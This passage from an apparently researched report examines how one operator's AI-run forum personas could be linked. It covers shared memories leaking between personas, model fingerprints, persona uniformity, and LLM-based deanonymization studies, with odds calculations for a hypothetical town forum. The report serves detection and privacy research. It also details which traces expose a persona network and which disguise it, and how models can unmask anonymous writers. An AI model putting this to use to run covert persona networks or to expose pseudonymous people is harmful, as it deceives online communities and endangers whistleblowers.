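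With a plain list of memories, seven models leaked in 56.2% of cases on average. Grouping the memories under headings, and letting a model add new headings where needed, reduced that average by 8.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest drop, from 69% to 55%. Leaving out memories that did not resemble the question reduced average leakage further, to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%.

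If an operator put all three personas' notes into one context under the headings Ruth, Colin and Tess, the headings might help about as little. Filtering by topic would be no better. Harold's message is highly relevant to a discussion about parking, so a topic filter would let Colin see it, but it should be withheld from him because nobody told him about it.

### Habits that pass between users

A filter that stops every private fact may still let one user's habits affect another user's results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that reuse their memory of past work for everyone in an organisation. In one example, a user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and later applies it to a request from someone who means the calendar year. The second person gets the wrong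 count, although nobody has revealed a secret or done anything wrong.

The researchers wrote 34 such habits and tested whether each one affected later tasks by running every task with and without the earlier conversation in the shared memory. The agents used GPT-4o and worked with two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU, or in a simulated Slack workplace. They could do all the tasks correctly without the earlier conversation, but including it changed between 57% and 71% of the results.

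Yang and colleagues then had a model clean each conversation before storing it. The model kept the facts and useful steps but removed personal preferences and local rules. The table shows the share of results that changed, before and after cleaning.

| Habit | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| How to treat data, such as rounding | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
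| How to carry out a task | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All habits | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the memory contained only conversation. Memories of work on hospital records also contained the program code behind earlier answers. Cleaning removed the sentence explaining a habit but left the habit in the code, which the agent then copied. A rounding rule may be a single instruction that someone could find and delete, but a way of carrying out a task shapes the whole program.

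The rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the habits to cause errors and tested them on related tasks. The difference between removing a habit from conversation and removing it from finished work is better evidence.

For personas, the finished work would be old posts. Suppose Ruth's most popular post opens with a question, compares the car park's cost with the library's budget, and ends with a joke. If the operation strips out everything private and gives Colin the post as an example, he may still produce the same question, comparison and joke. The operator might not notice, because a forum post has no right answer to check against. Even on the eICU records, where answers could be checked, 98% of the failures before cleaning were confident wrong answers rather than visible breakdowns.

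An agent can also keep a learned behavior after the memory it came from is deleted. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly learned new skills from records of its own work. Deleting harmful skills restored little of the lost performance, because the agent had already built later skills on them. Deleting those later skills as well restored more of the performance, but not all of it.

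### Summaries and combined facts

Lin and colleagues distinguish summaries from searches that return single entries, and say a system should release a summary only after checking every entry that contributed to it. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting an original entry fully removed its information from memory only when the deletion also covered the summaries.

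Strict tracking can make an agent worse at answering questions. In the experiment with LinEra, the system that erases every memory derived from a deleted source, deleting 1% of the turns reduced the agent's F-measure for question answering from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 when it had summarised whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when it had summarised four turns at a time. Short summaries reduce this loss because less material depends on any one source.

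Combining harmless facts can also reveal a new one. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 288 invented cases in which a sensitive connection emerged only across records from several sessions. The researchers concluded that checking which facts a system retrieves is not enough, because what those facts reveal depends more on how they fit together.

An owner filter would allow this when all the sessions belong to one user, and Colin may likewise draw conclusions from his own notes. A pooled summary can combine notes from several personas. Ruth might know that the baker is selling his van, Colin that a café chain is looking for premises, and Tess that the baker's daughter has moved abroad. None of them has been told that the shop is closing, but a summary of all their notes might include the conclusion that it probably is. It is unclear whose name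 should go on that conclusion.

### Where personas differ from users

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes ShareMem, a system that deliberately shares lessons between users. Each user's agent has a record of its own experience, a private store of that user's preferences, and access to a common collection of lessons about how to do tasks. After a task, the system first updates the user's own lessons, then uses the accepted changes to improve the common ones. An agent can therefore learn a better way to book a flight from one user without learning that user's seat preference.

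This is probably the closest design to what an operator would want, but the uniform behavior that a company would welcome in a thousand customers' flight-booking agents is a problem for personas meant to seem like strangers. If three of them learn the same way of answering the council, a moderator has a new reason to compare them.

Lessons can also contain private facts. "Harold talks freely if you ask about the shop" is procedural advice, but Colin can infer from it that Harold has been confiding in someone. Removing a fixed list of private topics would not be enough, since people differ in what they consider private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) therefore labels the facts in its tests using individual survey answers, so the same kind of fact may be private for one user and not for another.

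The measured leak rates also include events that a moderator would never see. Ruth's note could enter Colin's context a hundred times without noticeably changing his posts. Conversely, Colin could repeat Ruth's arguments every week while still scoring zero on a test for leaked private facts.

Plans are the hardest to fit into these systems. The tests with no leaks, such as Liu's 79 scenarios and Lum and Zhang's 450 trials, involved facts with a clear owner or audience. An operator's store would also contain entries like "say nothing about the shops until after the vote". If that instruction exists because of Harold's message, a correct record would list Ruth's private conversation as its source, and Colin could not receive it. If the operator marks it as shared, it will pass every filter, and Colin will stop mentioning the bakery at the same time as Ruth.

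## Measurements of how alike one model's personas sound

Even if each persona has its own notes, the same model may write for all of them. A model fingerprint is a regularity in text that shows which language model wrote it. If Ruth, Colin and Tess all have the same fingerprint, a moderator might suspect that they share an operator. How reasonable this suspicion is depends on whether the fingerprint stays the same when the persona changes, and on how many accounts run by other people also have it.

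### Many answers to one question

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They chose 100 of these, had 25 models answer each one 50 times, and compared the meanings of the answers using cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about wealth and success.

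Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak comparison because any two answers to one question share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody knows how this convergence compares with that among people's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

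When asked for metaphors about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so it would be weak evidence of who wrote a post.

The most useful result for linking personas, though a minor one, is that answers to unrelated questions had a median similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when two different models did. This measure can therefore help detect that two texts answer the same question, but it is hardly affected by whether the same model wrote them. It would not connect Ruth's post about drainage with Tess's post about the library, even if one model wrote both, but it might connect two strangers who each asked a chatbot for an objection to the car park.

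### Telling which model wrote a text

Programs trained to identify which model wrote a text do much better. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a program on 10,000 from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, so the models differ largely in which words they use. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "based on".

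The fingerprint also survived rewriting. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the answers and 91.8% after it had translated them into Chinese, but 58.1% after it had summarised them. However, the researchers trained a new program on each kind of rewritten text, so an investigator who didn't know that an operator had paraphrased a persona's posts would probably do worse.

Those models date from 2024. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on five families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, with texts of roughly 90 to 220 words. The researchers trained it on the oldest version in each family, then tested it on new subjects, newer versions or both. When they changed the subjects, they also told the models to write as a persona. The table compares this method with their own, ATLAS, which learns how each family writes and picks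 the one most likely to have produced the text.

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and versions as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects, written as a persona | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions of the models | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New subjects, persona and newer versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The older detection method's score dropped by less than five points when the model wrote about new subjects as a persona, so a persona does little to hide the model. A new version of the model is much harder to detect, at least until someone retrains the detector.

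Both studies gave the program a short list of possible models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave frontier models no list and asked them who had written each text. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 35.1% of the others. It rarely named the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

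Forum posts are usually shorter than these texts. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to write no more than 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. But many forum replies are a single sentence, and *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that AI-written social media posts become easier to detect as they get longer. An investigator can partly make up for the short length by reading many posts from one account.

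### One model playing many characters

Personas that share a fingerprint can still differ in opinions and personality, though the model may make them less varied than their descriptions suggest.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, wrote 1,144 personas with up to 26 characteristics, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play them. For seven of the models, the personas' answers to a personality questionnaire formed tighter clusters than real people's answers. Adding more personas did not close the gap. On one sensitive question, Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both tended to choose the same middle rating.

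Each persona also wrote three self-introductions. Depending on the model, differences between personas explained only 17% to 51% of the variation in seven features of their language. The rest was variation among each persona's own three introductions. A program that identifies personas by their style might therefore have trouble telling Ruth from Tess. However, this task had no human comparison, and none of the models was among the strongest available.

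More detailed descriptions may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that they made personas less distinct, both in the models' internal representations and in simulated behaviour. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

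A persona's choices can also show the model's habits. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models continue 40 stories as the characters. At 3,846 decisions, they checked what the model would have done without the character's personality. The personality changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. When it did, the model without the personality was usually more cautious. Ruth's profile could therefore describe a firebrand, and she might still be as restrained as Tess when arguing with the council. But all six models had this tendency, so it would be better evidence that AI was involved than that Ruth and Tess shared an operator.

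### Consistency as a warning sign

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposed looking for accounts that are too consistent. Olejnik gave eight political personas to each of four small models that can run on a personal computer or phone. Each model, in each persona, replied to 180 discussions from r/changemyview, once to the original post and once to a comment that the original poster had picked as the best answer. This produced 11,520 replies.

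Another run of one of the four models rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its persona's style, tone and politics. Without the discussion as context, each model averaged between 4.1 and 4.4. Including the discussion lowered the average by 0.12 for replies to posts and hardly changed it for replies to comments. The personas also kept to their ideology across topics. For the typical persona, the standard deviation of a separate ideology score was about 6% of its average.

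Olejnik suggests that an account with such a steady stance and manner in very different conversations deserves a closer look. This is worth testing, but the experiment didn't measure any human accounts, so it can't show that the personas were more consistent than people. Many people on political forums make the same argument in the same tone for years. The models also wrote each reply separately, with the full persona description in the prompt. They might drift from the persona over a long conversation, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues found.

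The personas' reaction to disagreement may be a more promising sign. They expressed their ideology more strongly when they replied to a counter-argument, even though it had convinced the original poster. For the far-left and far-right personas, the share of extreme replies rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. People often harden their positions during arguments too, so this would also need a human comparison.

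Even if the test worked, it would identify automated accounts one at a time. If Ruth were consistently angry and Tess consistently polite, neither fact would show that they had the same operator.

Olejnik also found that the choice of persona affected these scores more than the choice of model. This is consistent with the evidence for fingerprints, because the scores measured whether a reply sounded, for instance, sarcastic and right-wing, while the fingerprint includes habits that hardly affect the scores, such as how often a model uses "the".

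### What a matching model proves

Suppose one account in ten uses a particular model, and a perfect detector shows which ones. If Ruth and Colin are unrelated, the chance that both use it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they share an operator, the chance can't be more than 100%. The effect of a match on the odds is

odds after = odds before × P(both match if linked) / P(both match if unrelated)

so a match multiplies the odds of a link by at most 100. On a large site where the odds for a given pair start at one in a million, that leaves about one in ten thousand. If half of all accounts use the model, two unrelated accounts both match 25% of the time, and the factor falls to 4.

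Even these factors are high estimates, because they hold only if everyone who runs several personas uses this model for all of them. If operators use it only as often as everyone else, a linked pair has a 10% chance of matching, and the factor is 10 instead of 100.

| Share of accounts using the model | Unrelated pairs that both match | Largest possible factor | Factor if operators use it as often as others |
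|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 25% | 4 | 2 |

If 100 of the town forum's 1,000 accounts used the model, they would form 4,950 matching pairs. Even if all 50 linked pairs were among them, only about 1% of the matches would be real links. If 500 accounts used it, they would form 124,750 matching pairs, and at most 0.04% would be real links.

Detector errors weaken the evidence further. If the detector recognises 95% of the accounts that use the model and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 14% of all accounts. The largest possible factor then falls from 100 to 0.95² / 0.14², or about 46. Reading more of Ruth's posts can reduce these errors, but it can't raise the factor above 100, because strangers also use the same model.

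A match with Claude may not mean that someone used Claude. The three strongest detectors that Desai and colleagues tested each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts written by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If a forum had equal numbers of accounts using Claude and Kimi, nearly half of the accounts that looked like Claude would be using Kimi.

### Marks that fewer strangers share

A match is stronger evidence when few unrelated accounts would have the matching feature. Suppose only one in 10,000 has it. Even by the more cautious calculation, finding it in two accounts multiplies the odds that they are linked by 10,000. For a pair on the town forum, that would raise the odds from about one in 10,000 to about even.

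A private fine-tune, a model that the operator has trained further on its own data, could leave such a mark. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a program could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy at telling those two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The data used for further training seems to matter more than the starting model.

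But a fine-tuned model is only as distinctive as its training data. Those ChatGPT conversations came from a public collection, and anyone who trained a model on them might get a similar result. An investigator would also have no labelled examples from a private model, and would have to notice that a few accounts resembled each other more than they resembled any known model. Readers may not even recognise the text as AI-written. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people judging whether tweets were by a human or AI were right 61.2% of the time when the AI was an ordinary model, but only 53.9% when it was fine-tuned, about the same as the 54% they would have scored by always answering "human".

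A shared prompt can also make personas alike. If the operator tells all three to open with a question and mention the library's budget, their posts may have those features whichever model writes them. This similarity is stronger evidence of a shared operator when the prompt is unusual, since many people might ask a chatbot for "a polite objection to the car park". Models also don't always follow instructions closely. Olejnik asked every persona for replies of about 300 characters, but the shared instruction left little trace, as only 3% to 25% of the replies to original posts, depending on the model, came within a fifth of that length.

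Repeated invented details can be the most specific of the three. Suppose Ruth and Tess both mention a 1987 flood in the market square that never happened. They might share a prompt or a memory store, or Tess might have read about it in Ruth's post. But a model can also invent the same thing for unrelated users. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini often gives invented people the same few default names, so two accounts whose neighbours share one of those names might have nothing else in common.

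An investigator could check this by asking the model for many posts about the town's history. If the flood never appeared in 1,000 independent posts, the model would probably mention it in less than 0.3% of such posts. That would make coincidence less likely, though the accounts' real prompts might have been different from the investigator's. True personal details can also link accounts, but they raise different problems.

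### One operator using several models

An operator who uses a different model for each persona removes the simplest version of this evidence. If Ruth's posts look like Claude's, Colin's like ChatGPT's and Tess's like Gemini's, the three personas won't match. The mismatch doesn't show whether one operator runs all three, because one operator can use several models and unrelated accounts will often use different models too.

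The three personas may still sound more alike than three people would, because different models write similarly. Sun and colleagues measured how many words answers to the same prompts shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two answers from one model scored 0.66 on average, and answers from two different models scored 0.50, so changing the model reduces the overlap but leaves much of it.

One cause may be distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Ko and colleagues tested their method on six models openly distilled from GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it identified the right source for all six. It also classified 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts as closer to Claude's than to GPT's or Gemini's, the only three families it could choose from in this test. Kimi K2.6 is still distinguishable from Claude, since Claude Fable 5.2, which could name any company, correctly attributed 77%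 of Kimi K2.6's texts to its developer, Moonshot.

This resemblance does little to help a moderator link the personas. If most models write in similar ways, unrelated people who use them will also produce similar prose, which makes it even weaker evidence of a shared operator. Changing models disguises the personas' style more easily than the claims the operator has them make. The detector that compared the meanings of Telegram messages would probably still work if each channel used a different model, as long as they all repeated the same claim.

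## Experiments in linking accounts with language models

A language model can also help the observer by reading everything that two accounts have posted and judging whether the same person wrote both, which used to take a human investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of accounts. Deanonymization means finding out who is behind an account that doesn't use a real name, or which other accounts belong to the same person.

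The researchers first gave an AI agent web access and descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, after removing names and links. The agent correctly named 226 of them and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 each. The researchers think it relied on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is that identifying people now costs less.

### Four steps from posts to a match

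The agent depended on a search engine whose workings the researchers could not inspect, so they built a second system with four separate steps.

In the extraction step, a model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the writer. The paper's made-up example is a children's nurse in a small Canadian city who keeps pythons, brews mead and dislikes coriander.

The search step compares these summaries by meaning, much as the Telegram detector compared messages, and finds the most similar accounts. In one test, the right account ranked first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

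In the reasoning step, a model read the summaries of the shortlisted accounts (the top 15 or 100, depending on the experiment) and picked the most likely match. In two of the three experiments, a more capable model then checked the choice.

Calibration gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the system makes no guess if the score is below a threshold. In two experiments, the model output this score directly. In the other, a model compared proposed matches two at a time, and the system used the results to rank them.

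### Three sets of accounts with known answers

To get ground truth, the researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had the system search for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

The other two experiments split real Reddit users' writing in two. One compared what 9,781 people wrote in Reddit's main film community with what they wrote in five smaller ones, using only the films they discussed, their apparent ratings and the dates. The other compared 5,000 people's older comments with 10,000 sets of newer ones, with a one-year gap between the older and newer comments.

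The table shows the share of people the system matched correctly at thresholds where 90% or 99% of its guesses were right.

| Accounts | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |
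| Reddit film discussions | Search and reasoning | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Older and newer Reddit comments | Older method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Older and newer Reddit comments | Search alone | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Older and newer Reddit comments | Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Older and newer Reddit comments | Search, reasoning and ranking | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The 45.1% recall could change a great deal with a few more mistakes, because it represents about 445 correct matches and a precision of 99% allows only four or five wrong ones. In a separate test of how the number of candidates affects the system, recall at that precision was 33.0% with the same 89,000 users. The two tests agreed much better at 90% precision, where recall was 54.2% and 55.2%.

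The gap between 45.1% and 0.1% also overstates how much language models improve on the older method. That method comes from a 2008 study that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data, so Lermen and colleagues had to convert people's posts into lists of attributes before they could use it. The gap was much smaller on a sparse version of the original Netflix problem, where *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents identified 79.2% of people and a classical method identified 56.0%.

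In the film experiment, recall rose sharply with the number of films a person had mentioned in both halves. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of people with one film in common, 8.4% of those with two to four, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The last group had only 241 people, while nearly half of all people had a single film in common.

Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall figures are probably too high for ordinary accounts. People who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than an official account and a secret one. The researchers expect their false-match rate to apply better to ordinary accounts, because they see no reason the system would make more wrong guesses about them. That seems doubtful on a small forum such as the town forum, where members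 share a council and a bakery, so strangers would look more alike than strangers on Hacker News.

### When most accounts have no match

In the results above, every person the system looked for was among the candidates. A moderator usually has no such assurance, since most members of a forum have only one account there. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

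Here π is the share of the accounts being looked up that have a match. Among accounts that have a match, TPR (the true positive rate, or recall) is the share the system matches correctly, and FMR (the false match rate) is the share it matches to the wrong account. FPIR (the false positive identification rate) is the share of accounts without a match for which the system names one anyway. The formula resembles the earlier one for the town forum, but it counts accounts instead of pairs.

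Suppose a moderator looks up 10,000 accounts with a system whose TPR is 50%, FMR 2% and FPIR 1%. If half the accounts have a match, the system gets 2,500 right and 150 wrong:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 94%

If only ten of the 10,000 have a match, it gets five right and about 100 wrong:

0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 5%

Nearly all the errors now come from accounts with no match. To reach 90% precision without losing recall, the system would have to cut its FPIR from one in 100 to about one in 28,000.

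Lermen and colleagues report that their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their test set was too small to establish this. By their formula, the result requires a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of at most about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, so a single false match would have put the estimated rate at one in 5,000. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the system happened to make no false matches. Zero errors in 5,000 is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

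### Recognising a writer's style

Lermen and colleagues linked accounts mainly by what people said. Earlier researchers had more often used how people write, and they treated shared topics as a distraction. Weerasinghe and colleagues, for example, replaced most words with their part of speech for some of their measurements, so that two people who both wrote about football would not be mistaken for the same person. Their program needed only 40 comments per account to reach an AUC of 0.95 on Reddit. It reached 0.91 when matching Reddit accounts to Twitter accounts.

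They also ran it on 7,318 accounts from WallStreetBets, a Reddit community for amateur investors, and found 205 pairs with very similar styles out of nearly 27 million possible pairs. That is few enough to check by hand, but nobody knows how many of the 205 really shared an owner.

Language models can now judge writing style themselves. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested several against older programs on deciding whether two social media posts had the same author. GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek were the most reliable, while GPT-3.5 and Llama did worse than some of the older programs. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs of posts by different authors, so results from different studies are hard to compare. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines the two approaches by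 giving a language model measurements of each writer's style to reason about.

In the strongest recent results, models identified authors from a single text, without a list of suspects. Desai and colleagues, whose test of recognising AI models is described above, also asked models to name human authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. It gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Success depended on whether the person's writing was in the model's training data. A persona invented last month would have no writing there, but a model might recognise a human operator who writes the posts personally and has published a lot under another name.

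An operator who leaves the writing to a model removes most of that risk, and could also ask the model to imitate someone else, though models have been poor at this. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested GPT-4o's rewrites of emails, text messages and tweets in the style of real people against six programs that check authorship. The programs rejected most of the imitations, with the highest confidence for tweets. The model used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating.

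*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote another in the same style. A program that could tell real reviewers apart with an AUC of 0.96 accepted as genuine at most 2.5% of the imitations by five of the models. It accepted 32.5% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, which had copied hundreds of whole sentences from the originals.

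These results don't cover a determined operator. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which more elaborate attacks fooled such programs with imitations up to 78% of the time and disguised the true author up to 92% of the time. The operators who cloned an Iranian activist's Telegram account had thousands of his posts instead of three reviews, though a program might still have distinguished their messages from his.

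### One life or several

Lermen and colleagues' system links accounts largely by piecing together details of a person's life. Those details, such as being a nurse or keeping pythons, remain true when a real person opens a second account. But one operator may present Ruth as a retired teacher and Colin as a plumber with two sons. A model that compares professions, families and hobbies would treat these differences as evidence against a match, so it could do worse than a system that ignored biographical details.

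An observer would have to rely on things the operator didn't invent separately for each persona. Ruth and Colin might cite the same obscure blog about drainage, take an interest in the same side issues, make the same mistake about the number of parking spaces, or know about the bakery too soon. A human operator may also unintentionally give both personas details from his own life. If he has coeliac disease, both might know a surprising amount about gluten-free bread.

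The film experiment is the best guide to how well this might work, because it used no life stories. Average recall was low, but it was much higher for people with many films in common, which suggests that small similarities can add up over a long history of posts. Linking personas would be harder than linking film fans, because a film fan has one set of tastes, whereas an operator can give personas opposite opinions, as some of the networks caught in 2026 did. The observer would also have to distinguish the personas from sincere opponents of the car park, who cite much the same sources.

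The extraction step might discard knowledge leaks. In the experiment with older and newer Reddit comments, a model first removed comments that revealed nothing new about their writer, and another then listed lasting traits and skipped passing circumstances. Colin's remark that the bakery "goes in March" is about Harold's life, so the system could easily have discarded it. To catch the leak, an observer would need a different summary of each account, listing the facts it mentioned and when each one became public, which none of these experiments produced.

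### The search for a direct test

A direct test would mix several operators' invented personas with ordinary accounts and measure how often a model correctly linked personas run by the same operator. None of these studies did so, though a few come close in some respects.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, gave personas to five language models in a simulated social network. A program could identify the model from the wording of the posts 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The persona result was 14 times better than guessing, so the personas did affect the wording. But the experiment had no separate operators to identify, and finding that two accounts use the same model is weak evidence that the same operator runs both.

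*LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles as personas with different politics. The personas used common words such as "the" at nearly the same rates, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. But most English prose uses such words at similar rates, so this figure needs a comparison with unrelated writers. Section headings are more informative, since Llama-3.3-70B gave its personas nearly identical ones, while GPT-5-mini gave them almost entirely different ones.

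Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, provides some evidence about real operators. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* compared 10,659 agents' posts with their owners' posts on X. The average similarity was 0.288 between an agent and its own owner, and 0.205 between an agent and a random owner. Of 43 features, such as how often someone mentioned cryptocurrency or used capital letters, 37 were correlated between agents and owners. The correlations were weak, at most 0.17, but earlier research found that the consistency of one person's style across two websites was only about 0.10 to 0.15.

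About a third of the agents (34.6%) also revealed personal information about their owner, such as a job, an illness or money trouble, that was not in the agent's public description. If two supposedly unrelated agents mentioned the same owner's job and illness, that would link them much more firmly than a similar style. These agents often had access to their owners' files and were not posing as strangers, so an operator's personas might reveal less. *Form Without Function* compared how agents and owners describe themselves and found far less resemblance, with only 1.9% of topics in common.

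The direct test is hard to run on Moltbook because it requires operators known to run several agents, and hardly any X account there has claimed more than one. Similar names are weak evidence of a shared operator. One of the largest groups that Li found by name similarity consisted of 125 agents with names based on "Gpt", which many unrelated people could have chosen.

### The cost to honest users

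People use pseudonyms to report wrongdoing, escape an abusive partner or criticise a government, and many keep a second account to separate work from private life. Lermen and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could expose all these people. The researchers ran their agent on transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. The agent named 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. They could not be certain, and did not publish the names.

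The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts, including something she wrote in high school. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), passages of 150 words were enough, but the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Piper expects employers will soon be able to find out which former employee wrote an anonymous review of the company.

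The risk is therefore greatest for people with a long, consistent public record, and smallest for an invented persona with no past. A website that used these tools to look for sockpuppets could easily expose more honest users than operators. At 90% precision, one match in ten is wrong, so some of the people it accused would not have a second account.

Users can do little to protect themselves. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that nearly all software for disguising a writer's style treats each text separately, while an observer can combine everything an account has posted. The paper proposes a method that treats the posts together, but any improvement that protects whistleblowers would also help operators disguise their personas.

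Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites make it harder to copy posts in bulk. They are pessimistic about AI companies blocking the use of their models to link accounts, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They kept their code and data private, though they think anyone with moderate resources could already link accounts the same way with public tools.

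## Whether larger networks are easier or harder to find

Each persona an operator adds could be linked to any of the others, so a large network gives an observer many more chances to find a link. But an operator with many personas can have each one do less, and on a big platform they may be a tiny share of all accounts. Whether a larger network is easier or harder to find depends on the relative size of these effects.

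### More personas make more pairs

A network of n personas contains k = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair independently has a chance p of exposing a link, then

P(at least one exposed link) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at one in 100,000, this gives:

| Personas | Pairs | Chance of at least one exposed link |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.045% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 99.3% |

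Going from ten personas to 1,000 multiplies the number of pairs by 11,100, so the risk rises steeply. But the last row describes finding a link, not the whole network. On average, only about five of the 499,500 pairs would be exposed, involving roughly ten of the 1,000 personas.

The model also assumes that every pair of personas is equally likely to expose a link. Ruth and Colin argue about the same car park, but a persona on a gardening site in another country may never meet either of them. If the operator split 1,000 personas into 100 separate groups of ten, only 4,500 pairs would meet, and the chance of an exposed link would fall from 99.3% to 4.4%. Risk would then grow in proportion to the number of groups instead of the square of the number of personas.

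Some traces, such as a shared server or instruction file, can link personas that never meet. These break the independence assumption in a different way, because they expose all the pairs together or none of them. Anthropic linked 70 fake news sites through one installed copy of the software that ran them, and that copy would have been just as revealing if it had run only seven. With such a trace, adding personas hardly changes the chance of discovery, but it increases the number that a discovery exposes.

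### From one link to the rest

If the moderator of the town forum confirms that Ruth and Colin share an operator, Tess becomes much easier to find. The original test wrongly flagged about 4,995 pairs when it compared all 1,000 members with one another. Using it to compare the other 998 members with Ruth alone would wrongly flag about ten. The moderator can also look for whatever Ruth and Colin have in common, which nobody knew to look for before.

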